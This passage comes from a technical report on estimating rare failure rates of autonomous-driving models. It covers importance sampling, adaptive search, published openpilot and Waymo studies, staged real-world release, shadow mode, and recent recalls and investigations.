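The locked segments avoid both problems because only the chosen candidate runs on them. This leaves a single test, so its 5% false-positive rate holds. The drawback is a smaller sample. If a third of the 2,000 segments were locked, a difference of 22 to 4 on the whole suite would shrink to about 7 to 1, the borderline result for which the exact and mid-p tests disagree. A team whose candidates are this close to the incumbent needs to lock more segments or record new ones for the final comparison.

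## Estimating rare failure rates by searching for hard cases

Recorded segments of a rare situation run out quickly, but a simulator can produce as many new ones as a team wants. If it draws them as often as they happen on the road, nearly every run ends without incident. To measure a failure chance p with a relative standard error of ε, the team needs about

N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

runs. For a chance of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, that is about a million runs, which should contain about 100 failures.

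The failure rates of the two example models are even harder to estimate. If each run lasts ten seconds, the worse model fails once in 360,000 runs, so the team needs 36 million runs, or 100,000 simulated hours. One graphics processor would take almost five years to simulate them at the speed comma.ai reports for its world model, and 48 years for the better model. A faster approach is to run dangerous scenes far more often than they occur, then correct the estimated failure rate for this.

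### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this importance sampling. For cut-ins it works like this:

1. The team describes each scene by a few numbers, such as the gap when the other car starts to move over and the speed difference.
2. From recordings, it learns how often each combination occurs. This gives the natural distribution, P.
3. It chooses a second distribution, q, that draws dangerous combinations more often.
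4. It draws n scenes from q and runs the driving model in each.
5. It multiplies each failure by a weight, P/q, which corrects for how much q over-draws that scene.

The estimated failure chance is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here xᵢ is the i-th scene, and F is 1 if the model fails in it and 0 otherwise. The weight cancels the over-drawing, so the estimate is correct on average for any q that can draw every scene in which the model might fail.

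Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap of less than five metres. The model fails in 10% of these and never fails at longer gaps, so its true chance of failing is 1 in 10,000. The team draws short gaps in half of its runs instead of one in 1,000. Each short-gap failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have a short gap and 50 end in failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% would take 1,900 runs, compared with a million under plain sampling.

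The best q would draw only scenes that end in failure, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Practical methods try to approximate this sampler, since nobody can build it exactly without already knowing p.

### When a few weights dominate

Suppose the model has a second fault the team doesn't know about. It also fails in one of every 10,000 cut-ins with a longer gap, so its true chance of failing is about 2 in 10,000. The 1,000 runs include about 500 longer gaps, and there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in failure. If none does, the team estimates 1 in 10,000, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 14%.

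The other 5% of the time, at least one longer gap ends in failure. Each such failure has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, which is 1,000 times the weight of the other failures. One such failure raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000, ten times the true value.

A simple check is the effective number of failures, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each run's weight and the sums cover only the runs that failed. Fifty failures with equal weights count as 50. Adding one with a weight 1,000 times larger lowers the effective number to 1.1, which shows that the estimate depends mostly on that one run. But the check can't reveal an unknown fault that never appears in the runs, which is the more common case. The team still needs plain random runs to look for faults that its sampler doesn't target.

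Weights get more extreme as scenes get longer, because each weight is the product of the ratios of P to q at every simulation step. A ten-second scene with a step every tenth of a second has 100 ratios. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 14,000, and if each is 0.9, it is about 1/38,000. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, although a well-designed q reduces it.

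### Moving towards failures in stages

A team rarely knows in advance which scenes are dangerous. Adaptive methods start with ordinary scenes and use the results of each round to choose harder ones for the next. They need a graded measure of danger, such as the shortest time-to-collision during the run, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which of two passes came closer to failing.

Multilevel splitting estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger probabilities. The program might run 1,000 ordinary scenes and set a threshold at the time-to-collision that the most dangerous tenth fall below. It replaces the other 900 scenes with copies of the dangerous 100, then changes each copy slightly at random. It rejects changes that take a scene above the threshold and accepts the rest with probabilities that account for how common each scene is. It then repeats the process with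 the most dangerous tenth of the new set. If it reaches failures after four such stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

At best, splitting takes about 4,000 runs to estimate the failure rate with an error of 19%. Plain sampling would probably produce no failures in that many runs. In practice, splitting needs more runs because the altered copies resemble one another and the program may have to alter each one several times.

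The search can also miss a whole type of failure if the path to it doesn't look dangerous. A model that runs a red light on an empty road never has a short time-to-collision, so a search guided by that measure won't be steered toward such cases.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods that involved people from industry, reports that practitioners already use similar staged techniques and that they named scenes with many parameters as the main limitation. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) responds to this limitation by training a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used to generate images, to generate failures. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, the model's samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of the methods it was compared with.

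### The 2018 highway study

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used an adaptive method to test whole driving systems. They simulated six cars, one of them under test, on two kilometres of the I-80 motorway in California. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers recorded on the same road controlled the other five. To get a range of driving styles, the researchers trained several networks and learned how the weights varied between them. A scene had about 500 parameters, most of them weights of the network that controlled the other cars.

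The researchers used the cross-entropy method. Each round drew scenes from the current sampling distribution q, picked out the most dangerous 1%, and shifted q towards them, taking their natural frequency into account. After the last round, they drew a fresh set of scenes from the best q to make the estimate. The sampler had learned to box in the tested car and speed up the cars behind it by about 20%.

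O'Kelly and colleagues report that importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The gain in precision was smaller for the rarest event in their results for a system that drove by laser scans. With 100,000 runs, importance sampling estimated that event's probability at 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. Plain sampling gave the same estimate from the same number of runs, with a standard error of 14 in a million.

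This comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to train the sampler. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the error would have been about half as large. The camera-based system fared better because its sampler needed only 20,000 training runs. A sampler is worth training if it takes few runs or if the team can reuse it for later models.

The estimates may also be slightly too low. The study reports both importance-sampling and plain estimates for eight combinations of system and threshold. In seven of them, the importance-sampling estimate is lower than the one from the longest plain run, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. The eight results aren't independent, because the thresholds overlap, but a sampler that misses some failures would produce low estimates like these. The researchers had limited how far q could move from P, to keep the weights stable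 and the simulated drivers believable.

### openpilot in 2019

The following year, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha tested openpilot in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). They modified the software to run on ordinary servers in step with the CARLA simulator, so that results were repeatable. In each run, openpilot drove with five other cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway for up to ten seconds, with varying weather, positions, speeds and driving styles. A run counted as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes some very close misses.

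Openpilot failed in about one run in 10,000. A ten-second run at an average of 20 metres per second covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles, or 28 hours of simulated driving. The worse of the two example models fails 36 times less often.

Splitting alone cut the variance by a factor of up to ten, but it did worse than plain sampling for events more common than one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the importance sampler. The combination needed about a hundredth of the usual simulations for the same precision, this time counting the runs used for splitting. They checked the failure rate against a plain run of about 160,000 simulations, which should have contained about 16 failures, so the check itself had an error of about 25%.

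The failures fell into four groups, divided by weather (low sun or rain) and by the difference in speed between the cars. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision network correctly output a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planner used only the network's best estimate and accelerated into the car. Testing the network or the planner alone would not have found this fault.

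The figure of 1,250 miles depends heavily on assumptions about the road. CARLA had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used at the time. Every run also had five other cars nearby, so the figure doesn't describe quiet roads. The traffic model came from data, but the weather model did not. The researchers chose a formula that makes it rain in about 42% of runs. If two thirds of the failures happened in rain and it really rains 7% of the time, the failure rate would be about 35% lower, or one failure in roughly 1,900 miles.

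### Training the traffic to be dangerous

The largest reduction in testing comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The network changed only the most threatening car's behavior, and only at critical moments. Everything else followed natural traffic, so nearly all the ratios in the weight equalled one and the weights stayed manageable.

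Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful time steps, which made up more than 99% of the training data, and joined up the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, their method needed about 91,000 tests on average to reach the target standard error of about 18%. Plain sampling would have needed 190 million tests.

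The tested system crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs in the trained traffic but in only 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. Without weights, the estimate would have been about 20,000 times too high. But the weights also make the estimate less precise, because they differ so much from crash to crash. At that crash rate, 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, yet the 18% error is as large as a plain count of about 30 crashes would give.

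The team also reports that when one sampler's network learned from scenes it had chosen itself, crashes became more common during training, as intended, but the final estimate was too low. A sampler that finds many crashes may therefore still miss those that account for much of the failure rate. A long run without the sampler can serve as a check only if the driving model fails often enough to crash during that run.

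The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system without retraining, and was still about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling. This may be the most useful result for a team comparing two models. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on test tracks, where a real car reacted to simulated traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on another, compared with more than 20 million for plain testing.

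Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased" in the sense that it agrees on average with the one from simulated natural traffic, so it is only as accurate as that simulation. They varied the other cars and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

### Calibrating traffic to crash statistics

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes, so a traffic model trained on them may be badly wrong about how often dangerous driving occurs. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), for example, the baseline was a network that predicts what drivers will do next. It kept only the six most likely kinds of behaviour, so it under-represented rare, dangerous ones.

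Newer work also uses crash data. Liu and colleagues add human error to their simulated traffic by making each driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a moment. They then compare the simulated mix of crash types with real statistics, scale each kind of error up or down by a factor of at most two, and repeat until the two mixes match. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses a small library of crash records because there are too few to train a network. For each ordinary traffic scene, a vision-language model picks out an interaction that could turn dangerous. The program then retrieves a similar real crash to use as a pattern, while keeping the overall mix of crash types realistic.

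In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers tuned the simulation to crash statistics, so the match isn't independent evidence that the simulation is accurate. Even with a correct total, the simulation may produce particular dangerous gaps and speeds too often or too rarely. This matters because a driving model may fail at different gaps and speeds than people do.

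In this traffic, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that the system stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. An earlier version of the study (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3,500 test episodes, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers with 36 processor cores each. A small team could run a test of this size, but Autoware.Universe's crash rate is much easier to measure than those of the two example models because it crashes about every 330 miles.

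Much of what happens in a world model depends on random noise, which creates a further problem. The team knows exactly how likely each draw of noise is, but if one draw in a million makes a lorry swerve, that doesn't mean real lorries swerve once in a million scenes. The noise also has so many dimensions that weights based on it would vary enormously. It seems safer to search over ordinary parameters, such as gaps and speeds, than over the image noise.

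### Finding a failure is not the same as measuring a rate

A team that wants to repair its model needs only a realistic scene in which the model fails. It doesn't need to weight scenes by how likely they are, and it can search as aggressively as it likes. Researchers call this kind of search falsification. Norden and colleagues object that it often returns scenes that hardly ever happen, which doesn't help engineers decide what to fix first. Even rough estimates of each scene's frequency solve much of that problem.

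Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing P, because every weight contains it. In a separate test of 14 basic skills by Liu and colleagues, Autoware.Universe collided in 71% of the cases in which an oncoming car strayed into its lane, and in 79% of those in which a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing. Developers can use these results to decide what to fix first, but they can't calculate crashes per mile from them, because the researchers chose the cases to cover different levels of difficulty, not to match their frequency on the road.

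The number of failures that a search finds can't rank two models either, for the same reason that a suite built from the incumbent's failures can't. Instead, the team can run a search on each model, then draw scenes from a mixture of the two resulting samplers and the natural distribution. If it runs both models in every scene, the estimated difference in their failure chances is

d̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

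where Aᵢ is one if the incumbent fails in scene i, Bᵢ is one if the candidate fails, and w is P divided by the whole mixture. If a fifth of the draws come from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed five, because q is then at least a fifth of P everywhere.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* measures the size of the set of dangerous scenes, regardless of how often each scene occurs. It argues that for highly automated vehicles, this gives approximately the same comparison as crash rates. But its formula for the crash rate sums over the same set and weights each scene by its probability. The two comparisons can therefore disagree when one model fails in common scenes and the other in rare ones.

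### A tenfold error in frequency

Frequencies affect this method in the same way as exposure rates affect the team's suite, but errors tend to be larger because the search concentrates on the rarest scenes. Suppose that model A fails in 10% of short-gap cut-ins and nowhere else. Model B fails only in low sun with a stationary car ahead, also 10% of the time. The team knows that B's situation occurs 0.001 times an hour, but its figure for short-gap cut-ins is wrong by a factor of ten:

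| | Short-gap cut-ins per hour | Model A's failures per hour | Model B's failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, true values | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| First case, team's estimate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Second case, true values | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Second case, team's estimate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

In the first case, the two models' failure rates match those in the example, but the team concludes that the models are equally good. In the second, the models are equally good, but the team finds a tenfold difference. In either case, more simulation would only narrow the error bars around the wrong answer.

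Fitting a curve to recorded gaps can easily produce a tenfold error, because the curve has to extend to gaps shorter than nearly all of those in the data. Two standard choices, the normal and the logistic curve, look much alike in the middle when they have the same average and spread, but four standard deviations from the average, the logistic curve gives a probability 22 times higher. For the 297 cut-ins that de Gelder and Op den Camp recorded, the normal curve predicts 0.01 cases that extreme and the logistic curve predicts 0.2. The recordings would most likely contain none, so we couldn't tell from them which curve was right.

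If both models fail in the same scenes, the error matters much less for ranking them, because it multiplies both failure rates by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The team should therefore check how much each model's rate depends on each kind of scene. To see whether the ranking would change, the team can recalculate the weights with a different P. It can reuse all the old runs for this, as long as q drew enough of the scenes that the new P makes more common.

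### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

A search that makes other drivers dangerous will also produce crashes that no driver could have prevented. Nishiyama and colleagues had this problem when they tested a simple planner at a simulated junction. They combined 50 kinds of simulated driver with 300 starting positions, giving 15,000 runs for each of two situations. After each collision, they rewound the simulation two seconds and tried up to 100 other planner settings, and then the collision-avoiding substitute driver. The other cars could react to the new behaviour.

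| Situation | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the substitute | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

One avoidable collision revealed a real defect in the planner. When the car ahead stopped in a bend, the planner braked but then accelerated into it because its field of attention had become too narrow. In some of the unavoidable collisions, a simulated driver left its course and drove straight at the tested car, so these failures are better evidence about the traffic model than about the planner.

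"Not avoided" means only that these alternatives failed, and the result depends on how far back the rerun starts. Nishiyama and colleagues' car drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds were enough to stop. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² is still travelling at 18 m/s after two seconds, so the same two-second rule would label many more motorway crashes unavoidable. A team can rerun each failure from one, two and four seconds before impact and record the latest start from which the substitute driver still avoids the crash.

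Some unavoidable cases can be recognised without a rerun. If a car cuts in at a distance d and is slower by Δv, the car behind must brake at Δv²/(2d) or harder to avoid hitting it. With a speed difference of 10 m/s and a gap of 5 m, that is 10 m/s², more than most tyres can manage on a dry road. Liu and colleagues leave out cut-ins that need harder braking than any they observed in human drivers. This is sensible for a test of skill, but it ignores mistakes made before the cut-in.

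Counting unavoidable crashes as failures makes good models look more alike. If simulated drivers ram the tested car once in 1,000 hours whatever it does, the two example models appear to fail 0.002 and 0.0011 times an hour, which shrinks the tenfold gap between them to less than twofold. Reporting avoidable and unavoidable crashes as separate rates prevents this.

A driving model that is a single neural network has no settings to vary, so the team can instead hand control to the incumbent model two seconds before the candidate's collision. If the incumbent avoids the collision, the candidate's response in those two seconds was at fault. If the incumbent also crashes from there but doesn't crash when it drives the whole scene, the candidate made its mistake earlier, and the engineers should look further back in the run.

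## Releasing in stages and collecting surprises

A candidate that beats the incumbent in simulation can still have a fault that no recording or search has revealed. To find such faults, the team has to let the candidate drive real cars. The team should start with a few cars, decide beforehand what would end the trial, and keep the incumbent ready to take over again.

### Six stages

The hours and limits here are examples for a team whose incumbent fails about once in 10,000 hours:

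| Stage | What it can reveal | What stops the release | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop checks | Corrupted weights, swapped cameras, large errors in the plan | Path error 30% above the incumbent's, or a failed assertion that a person confirms on video | No car has changed |
| Simulated replay | Drift, poor recovery, weaving | A lane departure on an easy road that recurs on reruns | No car has changed |
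| Paired comparison | New failures, and whether the candidate fails less often | A higher weighted failure rate than the incumbent's, or a new collision that recurs | No car has changed |
| Staff cars, 200 hours | Faults in the device, the camera or one car's controls | One needed intervention | The driver selects the incumbent |
| Volunteers, 10,000 hours | Failures that happen once in a few thousand hours | Four needed interventions, or one crash | The team switches parked cars back remotely |
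| Everyone, in steps of 1%, 10% and 100% | Rare roads, weather and car models | A failure rate above the volunteers' limit, or one serious crash | As for volunteers, or the team disables the system in certain conditions |

The first three stages take a day or two of computing and put nobody at risk, so every candidate can go through them.

Staff cars test things the simulator leaves out, such as the real camera and the chip that runs the network. comma.ai once found that the rate of distraction alerts from its driver-monitoring network differed by 60% between the road and its offline tests. The tests ran on ordinary computers, while the device ran the network on a different chip at lower precision. But two hundred hours of staff driving are too few to measure how well a model drives, because a model that fails once in 1,000 hours has an 82% chance of completing them without a failure.

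The volunteers' limit of four failures comes from the Poisson formula. In 10,000 hours, a candidate as good as the incumbent averages one failure and reaches four only 2% of the time. A candidate that fails once in 1,000 hours reaches four 99% of the time, after 4,000 hours on average. The rule is much less likely to catch smaller differences, and stops a candidate that fails twice as often as the incumbent only 14% of the time.

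The last stage goes in steps because a model fails more often when more cars run it. comma.ai says more than 30,000 cars use its devices. If that many cars each drove an hour a day with the worse example model, it would fail 30 times a day. If only 1% of them ran it, it would fail about once every three days.

Switching back to the incumbent is quick only if the team has prepared for it. Each car should keep the incumbent in storage, so that a short message can switch models the next time the car parks. The car should also restore the earlier values of any settings the software learned while the candidate was driving. But switching back doesn't help if the incumbent has the same fault, which is quite likely when the fault is a surprise. The team then needs a way to disable the system in specific places or conditions, such as on one road or in snow.

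### How quickly a customer fleet gathers hours

A thousand volunteers who each drive an hour a day log 3,000 hours in three days. Five full-time test cars take more than three and a half months to log as many. Ranking the two example models requires 9,250 hours per model, which would take the volunteers 19 days and the test cars 22 months.

These figures hold only if the model is driving the whole time. For one earlier release, comma.ai counted 154,571 hours on the road, with openpilot engaged for 40,189 of them, or 26%. At that share, the volunteers need 12 days for 3,000 engaged hours and about ten weeks to rank the two models, which is still far quicker than the test cars.

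However, volunteers repeat their routes, so three days of driving cover roughly a thousand commutes three times each, in one week's weather. Recruiting more volunteers adds more new roads than extending the trial does, but only a longer trial adds snow and low winter sun.

People who install a test version are probably keener and more forgiving than other customers, so comparing their results with everyone else's would be unfair. The team can instead give each volunteer the incumbent or the candidate at random and switch models every week, so that both models drive the same commutes with the same people. The volunteers should know that they may have either model.

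### The risk to the public

The risk a volunteer accepts also falls on passengers, cyclists and people in other cars, who haven't agreed to it. On 21 September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary investigation of comma.ai's devices after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes them as crashes into stopped vehicles. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, stresses that the agency has reached no conclusion, and that a device being powered on doesn't prove openpilot was controlling the car.

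One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two people in the Toyota's back seats. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified. Staged release protects only people who run the version that was released in stages, and comma.ai can't make people who modify its published code release their versions the same way.

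The volunteers would drive the same hours with the incumbent anyway, so the trial adds only the difference in risk between the two models. If the candidate is the worse of the two example models, its 9,250 hours contain about nine failures instead of one. If drivers fail to catch one failure in 20, the eight extra failures lead to 0.4 uncaught ones on average. If the candidate is the better model, the trial prevents the same number of uncaught failures on average.

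Drivers may catch fewer failures as the models improve. Someone who used the better example model for an hour every day would see a failure about once in 27 years, and few people stay alert when failures are that rare. The team should therefore monitor the drivers' attention during the trial and not assume that a clean record means good supervision.

A trial also can't show much about the rarest crashes. If 30,000 cars each drive an hour a day with the system engaged 26% of the time, they cover about 2.8 million engaged hours a year. A type of crash that happens five times a year in that fleet has about a 2% chance of appearing in a 10,000-hour trial.

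A supervised trial seems defensible for a candidate that has passed the offline stages. It is not defensible for investigating a danger the team already suspects, because a simulator or a track with a dummy car can do that. Stationary vehicles are one such danger, and comma.ai warns on its website, as Infobae notes, that they can affect its cruise control. For *openpilot 0.10*, the company tested a change to its detection of stopped cars in 25 simulated approaches at various speeds. The published charts show the network's confidence that a car was ahead, which is useful but doesn't establish whether openpilot would have stopped in time.

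### Why a driverless service can't use the same shortcut

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to catch a failure, so if the worse example model drove one for 3,000 hours, its three expected failures would go uninterrupted. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, says of AI errors in the physical world, "You have to deal with the consequences of it."

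Waymo could put safety drivers in all its cars, but it would have to pay them for every hour of driving, as a team with test cars does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that human supervisors can unconsciously resolve new situations for the car. For example, a supervisor might wave a hesitant pedestrian across, and the team would never learn what the car would have done. Waymo benefits from this argument because it competes with companies trying to reach full autonomy from driver assistance, but the effect is plausible.

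Regulators also control where a driverless service may expand. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked California to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the plan on 14 August, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

### How surprises come to light

Interventions are the most direct signal, but few of them are failures. If volunteers intervene once every two hours, 3,000 engaged hours produce 1,500 interventions, and only about three of these are failures even for the worse example model. The team can find those three by replaying all 1,500 in the simulator. A failure that the existing tests did not predict is a surprise and becomes a permanent test.

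Drivers also learn to avoid a model's weak spots. If everyone switches the system off before a certain roundabout, the log will contain no failures there. A map of where people routinely disengage would reveal the problem.

Bookmarks capture things a driver found odd but didn't correct. Release notes reproduced by APILOT, a modified version of openpilot, list a button that marks an event during the drive for the driver to review later. *openpilot 0.10* introduced a bot on the chat service Discord. A driver posts a link to the drive with a short description, and the bot prepares a report with a video clip for the developers. These reports come from the most enthusiastic users and tend to concern what annoys people. Drivers are too busy to press a button in the most dangerous moments.

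A hard-braking trigger needs no action from the driver, but it misses every failure without hard braking, such as drifting out of the lane or rolling gently through a red light. It also misses cases where the model should have braked but didn't, unless the human brakes instead.

The software can also run the model silently while a person drives and record where the model's plan differs from what the driver does. With 1,000 volunteers and openpilot engaged 26% of the time, this adds 740 hours of comparisons a day. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as a different choice of lane. The method also can't detect mistakes that the driver and the model share, such as both missing a stop sign behind a tree.

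That last kind of failure is the hardest to find, because no driver reports it. One way to find it is to run an automatic checker over all the recorded driving, using the same failure rules as in the simulator. Waymo describes such a system, called the Critic, an AI model that looks for undesirable driving both on the road and in simulation. Waymo says that without a good one, the driving software risks being evaluated only by itself. A checker that relies on the driving model's perception of the scene will still miss whatever that model failed to detect.

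The overlap between two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose drivers intervene in 20 failures and a checker finds 15, including ten of the drivers' 20. The checker caught half of the drivers' failures, so it probably caught about half of all failures, which makes about 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so both missed about five. The real number missed is probably higher, because dramatic failures are easier for both to catch.

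People can also watch randomly chosen drives in which nothing seemed to happen. If they find no failures in a hundred hours, they can rule out only unnoticed failures that happen more often than once every 33 hours, but bad habits such as rolling past stop signs may well be that common.

Outsiders sometimes notice failures that aren't obvious in the company's own data. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, including one when a pupil was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A small team should give the public an easy way to report problems with its cars, and check each report against the recording.

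### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate runs in a customer's car and receives live camera images, but the incumbent or the human drives. The software records what the candidate would have done. If the two models disagree strongly roughly once an hour, 1,000 volunteers who each drive an hour a day with the system always engaged would produce 1,000 clips a day. At 30 seconds each, one person could review them in a little over eight hours. A stricter threshold for disagreement would leave fewer clips to review.

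The candidate doesn't control the car in shadow mode, so the team can test it this way before releasing it to the staff cars, and collect thousands of hours of driving on new roads without added driving risk. The device needs enough computing power to run both models. Otherwise, the car can upload its recordings and the team can run the candidate on a server.

Shadow mode is still an open-loop test, so it misses slow drift and poor recovery. Templeton (2019) similarly wrote in *Tesla's simulator is not that important to them, they say* that Tesla's fleet of 400,000 customer cars let the company test new software in real situations, but mainly "in an instantaneous way".

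Shadow mode can also exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose both models are approaching a red light at 15 metres per second. The candidate would start braking 60 metres before the line, at 1.9 m/s². The incumbent, which controls the car, waits until 40 metres, and by then the candidate plans to brake at 2.8 m/s². The log then shows the candidate braking harshly, although in control it would have braked more gently than the incumbent.

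comma.ai has used shadow mode for a component that suits it better than a driving model does. *openpilot 0.9.9* included a program that estimates how long each car takes to respond to a steering command. In that release, openpilot logged the estimates without using them. The company checked the data that came back and switched the feature on in the next release, 0.10. The test worked because a car's steering delay is the same whether or not the software uses the estimate. A driving model's situation, by contrast, depends on what it has just done.

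### comma.ai's release data

comma.ai's model reports, public since version 0.9.9, let outsiders look at how a model handled particular scenes before they install it. Drivers can also choose between a release version, a staging version that receives releases slightly early, and a nightly version that the company warns may be unstable. Even small projects can do this. sunnypilot's *Definitions* describes similar development, staging and release versions for another modification of openpilot, with feedback from the community as a condition for finding faults before release.

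comma.ai's *Roadmap* sets the goal of publishing a nightly version only after 1,000 hours of hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the software runs on real devices outside a car. The ten devices that the company keeps running in a testing closet could do this in about four days. Such a test finds crashes of the software and overheating, but not bad driving.

A third-party summary, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates the full release of *openpilot 0.11* to 17 March 2026, eight weeks after its driving model reached the nightly version. comma.ai doesn't report how many hours people drove with the nightly version in that time. If 200 people each drove with it for an hour a day, with the system engaged 26% of the time, they would have driven about 3,000 engaged hours, enough to expect three failures from the worse example model.

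The company does publish a chart of how often drivers used Experimental mode, in which the driving model controls speed as well as steering. For each version, it shows the share of segments with the mode on, counting only cars that support it. Version 0.11 has the highest share so far, and *openpilot 0.11* reports that nightly users now prefer the mode to openpilot's conventional cruise control.

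This is good evidence that people like how the model drives, but weak evidence that it is safe. Hardly any driver could notice a difference in safety between two good models. About 5.5% of people who drove the worse example model for an hour a day over those eight weeks would see a failure, compared with 0.6% for the better model. The rest can judge only comfort and convenience, and they may like a model that keeps up with traffic by leaving too small a gap.

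Drivers also choose where to engage the system, which can distort the overall failure rate. Suppose the incumbent fails once in 10,000 hours on motorways and once in 500 hours in cities, and drivers use it in cities only 5% of the time. Overall, it fails about once in 5,100 hours. The candidate halves both rates, so drivers trust it more and use it in cities 30% of the time. Overall, it fails about once in 3,000 hours, so it looks much worse than the incumbent even though it fails half as often on each kind of road. Conversely, a model that drivers use only on empty motorways would look better than it is. Comparing failure rates separately for each kind of road removes most of this effect.

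Usage data works better as a warning. If the share of driving done with the system engaged falls sharply the week after an update, something has probably gone wrong, and the team should find out where people stopped using it.

### Waymo's release governance

Waymo combines measurements with expert judgement in every deployment decision, according to its 2026 account. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review each release. Some concern driving, such as how the predicted collision rate at each level of severity compares with that of human drivers. Others cover cybersecurity, blocking traffic, and whether engineers have dealt with known bugs.

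The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can block a release, and Favarò and colleagues report that this has happened.

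The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage between cities according to how well Waymo knows them. After launch, a field-safety team watches for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service.

Waymo's published process is much more formal than comma.ai's, as it should be for cars without drivers. But outsiders can't check either company's decisions, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets and *openpilot 0.11* doesn't state what result would have stopped the release. A small team doesn't need three tiers of approval, but it can still write down its limits in advance, cap the hours in each stage, and give someone who didn't train the model the power to stop a release.

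Waymo's process has not prevented surprises. Waymo (2026) counts 270 million driverless miles, or about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour, and new faults still appeared that year. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road. Waymo could respond quickly because it owns every car. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. By then, the whole fleet also had an interim software update, and Waymo began a formal recall of 3,791 vehicles four days later.

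Problems with closed motorways took longer to resolve. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports more than a dozen cases since early April in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving in May, updated the software and announced a recall in June. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports another recall in November over closed motorway lanes. By then California had barred Waymo's cars from motorways, and the company stopped driving on motorways nationwide while it worked on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

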